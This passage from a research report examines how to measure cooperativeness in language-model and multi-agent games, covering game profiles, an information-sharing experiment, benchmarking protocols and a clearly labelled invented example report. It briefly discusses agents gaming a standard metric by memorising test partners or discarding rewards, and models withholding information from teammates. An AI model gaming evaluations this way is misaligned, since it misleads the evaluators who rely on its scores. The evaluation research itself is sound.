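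Even that result is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe models with low withdrawals as conserving a shared resource, but they also say that models that invest in team production do better. In O-Ring, a player invests by withdrawing, and payoffs don't rise or fall steadily with the amount withdrawn. If every player withdraws 5 units, both groups fall short of the required output and each player loses 5. At 6 units the groups succeed and each player gains 14, while at 10 they still succeed but each player gains only 10. A straight-line relationship between withdrawals and report scores can't distinguish a model that invests too little from one that invests the right amount.

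The two largest figures in the table, those for the two common-pool games, also need careful interpretation. A change of 0.651 in quality would be enormous on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two games are nearly the same and their figures have opposite signs. A model that took one standard deviation more than average in both would have an expected gain of only 0.13. Kumar and colleagues interpret the opposite signs as an indication that models' sensitivity to punishment matters, but a regression also tends to produce large opposite figures when two measures overlap heavily. When the researchers estimated the game profiles separately before relating them to the reports, the figures shrank to 0.418 and −0.261.

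The whole regression explained about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. These figures include the effects of general capability and the scientific task, so the game profiles account for only part of them. The paper's uncertainty ranges are also probably too narrow. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of models and working conditions, but each model has the same game profile in all of its combinations. That leaves 41 cases for comparing profiles, from which the regression estimates the effects of six game measures and five capability measures. The published regression has no term for other features a model has in all its runs.

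In one experiment within the study, prompting the models to think about what others believed and wanted moved their play closer to the best outcome for the group. The same kind of prompt made the scientific reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality. It seems that a model can become more cooperative in the games without becoming much better at working with others on tasks like the reports.

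Scores also varied far more between games than between model families. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, play in Weakest-Link was 0.52 closer to the best outcome than play in Collective Risk, while the typical difference between model families was about 0.08. As with the three agents at the start, this doesn't rule out a stable ranking of models, but it means that a model's average depends heavily on which games are chosen.

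Some of the smallest models were consistent across games, but apparently because they chose high numbers whatever the rules were. They took almost the maximum from the common pool, which looks selfish, and chose almost the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, which looks cooperative. In Collective Risk they contributed about nine tokens per round when one would have been enough. Any score that rewarded large contributions would have rated these models as generous, which is one reason to include games where the cooperative choice is a low number.

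The profiles may still be useful for screening models. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, while one run of the scientific task took 10.4, and about 20 repetitions were enough for a steady estimate. But anyone picking models for a particular kind of team would first need to find out which games matter for that kind of work.

### Willingness and competence in one task

Cooperativeness needs a separate measure only if general ability doesn't already determine it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compares eight language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with the number of tasks completed by groups of ten copies of each model. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71). OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%.

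Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The figure is also based on completed tasks, which depend on competence as well as cooperation.

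The paper's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that separates the two. Each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents, who lost nothing by sharing. In one condition, the system automatically sent every necessary request, so agents only had to decide whether to answer. In another, the system answered every request truthfully, so any shortfall had to come from agents failing to request information or submit finished work. The table gives the results as a percentage of the best possible performance.

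| Model | Normal conditions | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly under normal conditions, for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but struggled to request and use it, while o3 shared little but did almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed. A single score would have placed both near the bottom without showing that they needed different remedies. Explicit instructions helped the models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

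The results for o3-mini give reason to doubt that cooperativeness is stable even within one task. Under normal conditions, o3-mini gave truthful answers to 95% of requests. When an automatic system made the requests, groups of o3-mini agents completed only 17% of the possible tasks, which the paper attributes to withholding. The agents, the task and the cost of sharing were the same in both conditions. However, the automatic system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have received many more requests and ignored most of them. A researcher who had tested o3-mini in only one of these conditions would have misjudged its behavior in the other.

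### Separate scales for separate tendencies

These results favour a set of narrower measures over one score for cooperativeness. In its call for research, the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly asks for evaluations of several cooperation-relevant propensities and distinguishes these from capabilities. With separate measures, o3 would score high on competence and low on sharing information. Its tendency to punish and its competitiveness would each have their own scale, as competitiveness does in Romero and colleagues' battery of tests.

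Narrower measures can still be combined when the data justify it. If willingness to share information, to contribute money and to keep agreements turned out to be closely correlated across many agents, one score could stand for all three.

Propensities also need a different kind of scale from capabilities. Tešić and colleagues' method assumes that more of an ability never hurts, and they regard a capability model as unrealistic if it predicts success at low and high levels but not in between. That assumption is sensible for a skill such as recognising a convention, but an agent can forgive too readily, punish too harshly or give away too much. A measure of propensity must therefore allow for success in the middle of the scale and failure at both ends.

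Collective Risk shows how badly too much cooperation can turn out. The table gives each player's expected savings when all ten players contribute the same amount in every round. One token per round is enough to reach the target of 100. (The paper gives the fair share as about 1.25, which would be right for eight players.)

| Tokens contributed per round | Target reached | Expected savings per player |
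|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 50 |
| 1 | Yes | 90 |
| 5 | Yes | 50 |
| 9 | Yes | 10 |

Players who contribute five tokens per round do no better than players who contribute nothing and accept the risk. The small models that contributed about nine per round would have kept only about 10 tokens each, a fifth of what players who contributed nothing could expect. Measured by average contribution, these small models would be among the most cooperative in the study.

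Excessive cooperation can also benefit others, as GPT-4o's did in *CoopEval*. An evaluator who wants agents to help others no matter how much they lose themselves might approve of this behaviour, but one who wants agents to resist exploitation would consider it a fault.

A two-sided scale requires a definition of the right amount, which differs from game to game. In Weakest-Link the best effort for the group is 10, in O-Ring the best withdrawal is 6, and in Collective Risk the best contribution is 1. The right amount also depends on what the other players do. If five of the ten players in Collective Risk contribute nothing, the other five can still reach the target by contributing 2 tokens per round, and they keep 80 tokens each instead of an expected 50 if they all give up. If nine contribute nothing, the last player can reach the target only by contributing everything it has.

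## What would a standard benchmarking protocol have to specify?

A cooperativeness score of 0.7 means little unless the reader knows which game it comes from, who the co-players were and how many training runs it covers. A benchmarking protocol fixes these choices in advance so that readers can compare results from different research groups. Researchers on team games already have a protocol, which is the nearest precedent for mixed-motive games.

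### The protocol for team games

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) begins by reviewing how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 evaluated their methods. Of these, 33.8% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and 26.6% didn't say whether their main result was a mean, a median or something else. The number of training runs ranged from 3 to 100, and many papers didn't report how often they tested the agents during training or how many episodes they used for testing.

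These gaps make published numbers hard to compare. The most popular benchmark was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights battles on maps from a video game. Papers that tested the QMIX method on the same map reported very different win rates. Some had used different versions of the game or trained for longer, but results also differed between papers that used the same version and the same amount of training.

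SMAC has 23 maps, and most authors used only some of them. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original data, which cover 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX performed better than a related method, VDN, and learned faster. On a subset of six maps, a typical number for a paper, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. An author could therefore reverse a conclusion by choosing the maps after seeing the results.

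The table gives the main defaults of the protocol that they proposed in response.

| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Training budget | 2 million steps |
| Training runs | 10 for each method on each task |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training |
| Measures | Return, plus the environment's own metric, such as win rate |
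| Scaling | 0 for the lowest return among the methods compared, 1 for the highest |
| Combining tasks | Interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval |
| Publication | All settings, code and raw evaluation data |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme runs can't dominate it. To get the confidence interval, a researcher redraws the runs at random within each task, with repeats allowed, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated means form the interval. The protocol also requires researchers to use as much computation to tune rival methods as they use to tune their own. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each environment to set a compulsory set of tasks, rather than leaving the choice to the researchers who use it.

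### How far researchers follow it

There is little evidence on uptake. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share without a measure of uncertainty had barely changed, at 31%, and the share that gave the number of test episodes had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%. But the protocol appeared only in September 2022, so most of these papers could not have followed it.

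Later studies have partly adopted the protocol. Bettini, Prorok and Moens (2023) built its reporting tools into *BenchMARL*, a software library that also supports Melting Pot, but their published results use three training runs. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, cited the protocol's warnings about over-reliance on SMAC and tested 11 methods on other team games. Several methods that had led on SMAC did worse than standard ones on these games. Yet the study used five runs, unscaled returns as the main score, and 75% confidence intervals, which are less than 60% as wide as 95% intervals from the same data. *GARDEN* (2026) uses ten runs but reports standard errors.

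The last column of the next table gives the smallest difference between two methods' averages that would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test, given the number of runs. The difference is measured in standard deviations between runs.

| Source | Runs per method | Uncertainty reported | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsane and colleagues (protocol) | 10 | 95% interval | 0.94 |
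| *GARDEN* | 10 | Standard error | 0.94 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 5 | 75% interval | 1.46 |
| Bettini and colleagues | 3 | 95% interval | 2.27 |

Even ten runs may be too few. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight single-agent methods about 334,000 times in each of 14 environments, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate ordinary benchmark studies. When all environments counted equally, the usual 95% intervals missed the true value too often unless a study had at least 50 to 100 runs per method in each environment. Few researchers have enough computing power to do that many runs in mixed-motive games. In Melting Pot's published experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps, 500 times the default number for team games.

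Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores should not be the only evidence for a method, and recommend controlled experiments on how it works. Switching off the beam in Harvest was one such experiment, and it explained why the orchard recovered, which more training runs could not have done. A protocol for cooperation could reasonably keep ten runs as a minimum, as long as researchers don't treat small differences as established.

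Standard rules would still prevent some false claims of progress. In the related field of offline multi-agent learning, where agents learn from recorded data, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) found in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* that simple, well-implemented baselines often beat newer, more complicated methods.

### What mixed-motive games add

Gorsane and colleagues limit their protocol to team games, where a higher return is always better. In a mixed-motive game, authors first have to state whether they are claiming a good outcome, cooperative actions, a propensity or a capability. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* require metrics to be well justified and theoretically principled. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Foundation adds that many capabilities are dual-use. An agent that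 predicts its partners well can use this skill to help or exploit them, so a high score for prediction is not evidence of a cooperative propensity.

The protocol must also name the rewards used for scoring, which may differ from those the agents learned from. This choice can affect which methods do best. *Coopetition-Gym v1* can reward agents with their own payoffs, with their own payoffs plus a weighted share of their partners', or with the group average. It compares methods that train agents independently with methods that give them shared information during training. The leading type of method differed between the first two kinds of reward in 11 of the 20 environments. The simplest default is to score every method with the game's original, undiscounted rewards and to state that a point is worth the same to every agent.

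Scaled scores need fixed reference points. Under the team-game protocol, if researchers test only two methods and these earn 590 and 600 points in every run, the methods score 0 and 1 despite being almost equally good. A mixed-motive protocol can instead set 0 at the group return of selfish agents and 1 at that of the best joint play. If those returns are 200 and 700, the two methods score 0.78 and 0.80. This scaled return equals 1 minus *M3-BENCH*'s measure of lost welfare when selfish play is the baseline. For its collective-action games, *Coopetition-Gym v1* calculates both reference points from theory, using an equilibrium in which agents free-ride as the lower point and the best outcome for the group as the upper one. In a game like Harvest, researchers can only use the best joint play found so far, so they need to publish raw returns that others can rescale when someone finds a better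 policy.

The rule for the final test also needs to change. Picking the "best joint policy found during training" requires ranking the policies. If researchers rank them by group return, they may pick one from a period when one agent was exploiting the rest, or from an early stage when clumsy agents had not yet damaged the orchard. Testing the policies the agents have at the end of training avoids the need for a ranking.

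The protocol also has to specify the partners an agent is tested with. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to say whether they test agents in self-play or with a distribution of co-players, and to describe that distribution. Returns recorded during training are not enough. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that they mix an agent's own learning with its teammates' adaptation. A usable partner set would consist of published policies that no longer learn, including cooperators, defectors, partners that reciprocate, partners that occasionally defect by mistake, and agents trained with the same method in separate runs. Researchers would report the agent's and the partner's returns separately for each kind of partner.

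A standard protocol has to withhold some tasks during development. These should include whole environments, because a test on new episodes of a familiar game can't detect a policy hard-coded for that game, like the one that won the Melting Pot contest. Keeping tasks unseen takes discipline. *GARDEN* acknowledges that its researchers had examined one of its held-out scenarios in pilot experiments.

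Finally, authors need a rule for undefined values. *Coopetition-Gym v1* marks training runs that ended in invalid numbers with one symbol and runs that took too long to finish with another, and never silently averages either into a result. Measures of cooperation need a similar rule, since the formulas for E, S and M all leave some cases undefined. For example, M is undefined in Clean-up runs where nobody cleans. If that happens in four out of ten runs and M averages 0.8 in the other six, reporting only the 0.8 would hide four complete failures.

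The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If eight of ten runs score 0.8 and the orchard collapses in the other two, which score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.64 but the interquartile mean is 0.8. The team-game protocol partly guards against this by requiring a plot of the share of runs that exceed each score. For a game about shared resources, stating the number of collapsed runs would be clearer.

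### Acceptance tests for a metric

A protocol can specify all of this and still have poor construct validity, meaning that its score doesn't capture the cooperativeness it is supposed to measure. The four tests below are this report's proposal, based on known failures of existing measures rather than on a published standard.

1. **Known groups.** In a solved game, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the metric should separate agents known to cooperate from agents known to defect.
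2. **Rescaling.** The metric should rank the same behaviours in the same order after a programmer multiplies one agent's rewards by a positive number.
3. **Incompetence.** Selfish agents should not score higher merely because they have become clumsier. A researcher can check this by replacing a growing share of their moves with random ones.
4. **Agreement.** Across a varied pool of agents, the metric should give a similar ranking to other measures of the same concept.

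The Cooperative AI Foundation is open to projects close to the first test, which develop uncooperative agents to check whether evaluations detect them. It says the agents' uncooperative properties should be ones that realistic training could produce. Otherwise a metric might detect only crude defectors that nobody would deploy.

The next table applies the tests to total return, equality (E), sustainability (S) and the three reciprocity scores of Lerer and Peysakhovich.

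| Measure | Known groups | Rescaling | Incompetence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | Passes: 600 for two cooperators, 200 for two defectors | Fails | Fails in Harvest, where untrained agents score near the peak | Mixed: can contradict Nash welfare |
| E | Fails: 1 for both pairs | Fails | Fails: agents can be equal because all do badly | Passes for pairs with positive returns |
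| S | Fails: 50.5 for both pairs | Passes | Fails in Harvest | Fails: can contradict survival time |
| SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC | Pass together | Pass if the test partners stay the same | Mixed: depends on the skill of the test partners | Mixed: partly agree with *M3-BENCH* |

Total return fails the rescaling test because it adds up different agents' points. It can also rank outcomes differently from Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma example, exploitation gives the agents 5 and 0, while mutual defection gives them 1 each. Exploitation therefore has the higher total (5 against 2) but the lower product (0 against 1).

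E fails the rescaling test too. Returns of 4 and 4 have an E of 1, and returns of 2 and 6 have an E of 0.75. Tripling the first agent's rewards changes the returns to 12 and 4 in the first case and 6 and 6 in the second, so the two values of E swap. S passes because rescaling rewards doesn't change when they arrive.

The reciprocity scores do best, distinguishing tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection, although IncentC alone would rank the unconditional cooperator below the defector. Tripling one player's payoffs triples every score measured in that player's points, so the order of strategies stays the same. But in games without labelled moves, the test cooperators learn from the sum of both players' rewards, so retraining them after the payoffs change could produce different partners and therefore different scores.

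An agent that chooses at random in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 225 for SelfMatch, −50 for Safety and −150 for IncentC. Its SelfMatch is higher than a constant defector's 100, but its IncentC is far below tit-for-tat's 196, so the three scores together distinguish random play from reciprocity. They are more likely to mislead when the test partners lack skill. *M3-BENCH*'s reciprocation score also ranks tit-for-tat first, but it gives 0 both to an agent that always cooperates and to one that always defects, while their IncentC scores differ by 100 points.

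None of the measures clearly passes all four tests. A measure that fails one can still be useful, and total return doesn't need to pass the rescaling test if researchers agree that a point counts equally for every agent. But a failure limits what researchers can claim, and they should not present E or S alone as evidence that agents cooperate.

### One index or a profile of scores

If no single measure passes, a benchmark can either combine several into an index or report them side by side as a profile.

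The best argument for an index is that a developer who can deploy only one of two methods has to choose between them. If each method scores higher on some measures, a profile of separate scores leaves that choice to the reader's judgment. A profile also gives authors more chances to find a flattering number, since five measures in nine environments produce 45 results. An index that researchers fixed in advance would need only one test, and its weights would be open to criticism.

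The best argument for reporting a profile of scores instead of a single index is that the ranking can depend on the weights, and no experiment can determine which weights are right. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.5 for equality, while another scores 0.7 and 0.8. The first has the higher index if efficiency gets more than 60% of the weight, and the second does if it gets less.

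This conflict also occurs in practice. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares three ways of governing a population of agents. The unconstrained version produced the most cooperation but ranked last on fairness, autonomy and integrity, while the most tightly governed version ranked first on those three and last on cooperation. These rankings held in all five repetitions. An index would have reduced this trade-off to a single winner. Evaluators of language models have faced the same choice. The HELM benchmark, as described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports accuracy, robustness, fairness and other qualities as separate metrics.

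A profile of separate scores is a better standard for cooperativeness than a single index because its components measure different things and don't reliably rise together. It can keep much of the index's protection against selective reporting if researchers name one primary measure before they run the experiment. A profile also preserves information that an index loses, and anyone who needs an index for a particular decision can calculate one from it.

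### Gaming, saturation and maintenance

Once a measure becomes a standard, researchers have a reason to optimise for it. An agent trained to raise E could learn to throw away its own rewards whenever its partners had little. An agent tested with a small set of published partners could learn to recognise each one and respond with a memorised strategy, which would look like reciprocity in the scores.

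One safeguard is to have someone other than the developers run the final test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this for AI agents that try to improve scientific models. One agent develops a solution, a second runs it on hidden test data, and a third inspects the record for cheating. A benchmark for cooperation could publish one set of partners for development and keep another hidden for testing. The organisers would have to replace the hidden partners from time to time, because each round of published scores reveals something about them.

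Benchmarks also become less useful over time. By 2021 the best methods won close to 100% of battles on most of SMAC's popular maps. According to Singh and colleagues, the designers found that an agent could succeed by memorising what to do at each time step, without responding to events. They then released SMACv2, which generates its scenarios at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same history as an example of how standard benchmarks age.

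The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to explain why AI progress won't quickly saturate their metrics, and suggests a sliding scale of difficulty. Social dilemmas suit this well because a designer can make them harder by lowering the multiplier in a public goods game, adding agents to Harvest, or slowing the regrowth of its apples. The designer can then report the hardest version in which a method still sustains cooperation. But randomly generated tasks can make research less precise, according to Gorsane and colleagues, who therefore prefer fixed sets of tasks for some questions.

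Somebody has to maintain the benchmark. Each release needs a version number that covers the game's rules, the reference returns and the partner policies, since changing any of them makes old scores incomparable with new ones. The reference experiments for *Coopetition-Gym v1* cost $10,500 in computing, and a maintainer would have to repeat part of such a study after every major change. The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers projects to extend an existing benchmark if a suitable one exists, which would also spread these costs. In 2025 it planned to organise a community-driven suite of benchmarks and evaluations, which could be a good place to keep the shared definitions and partner policies.

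### An example report

The following report shows what such a protocol would produce for an imaginary training method, method X, in Commons Harvest. All of its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents show restraint (a propensity) and keep the orchard productive (an outcome) |
| Primary measure, named in advance | Scaled group return in self-play |
| Game | Open map, version 1.0, 7 agents, 1,000 steps |
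| Scoring rewards | 1 point per apple for every agent, undiscounted |
| Reference points | 200 apples for selfish agents, 700 for the best known joint play |
| Training | 10 runs per method, 200 million steps each, 20 settings tried for each method |
| Testing | Policies at the end of training, 100 episodes per run, no further learning |
| Undefined values | S leaves out agents that eat nothing, and the report counts the episodes affected |

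The results in self-play, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, are:

| Measure | Method X | Rival method | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group return | 550 | 500 | 200 |
| Scaled group return | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.81) | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.72) | 0 |
| Runs in which the orchard collapsed | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| E per episode (lowest possible value 0.14) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| S as a share of the episode | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
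| Episodes in which an agent ate nothing | 12 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Scaled group return on a held-out map | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.28 to 0.60) | 0 |

The results with different co-players, as average apples per agent, are:

| Group | Method X agents | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven method X agents from the same run | 79 | – |
| Seven method X agents from different runs | 74 | – |
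| Six method X agents and one selfish agent | 62 | 140 |
| One method X agent and six selfish agents | 18 | 31 |

The researchers tested the method X agents' skill by briefly retraining copies of them to eat as fast as possible. The copies ate 24 apples each in the first 100 steps, compared with 25 for selfish agents. The original agents therefore probably had the skill to harvest faster but were holding back.

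These results support the claim that agents trained with method X show restraint with one another, even when they come from different runs. They don't show that method X is better than its rival, because the difference of 0.10 in scaled return has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.27. The advantage over selfish agents is also smaller on the held-out map. The main weakness appears only in the tests with other partners. A selfish agent that joins six method X agents eats 140 apples, whereas another method X agent in its place would eat 79. Agents trained with method X therefore learn to restrain themselves but not to discourage a newcomer from exploiting that restraint.
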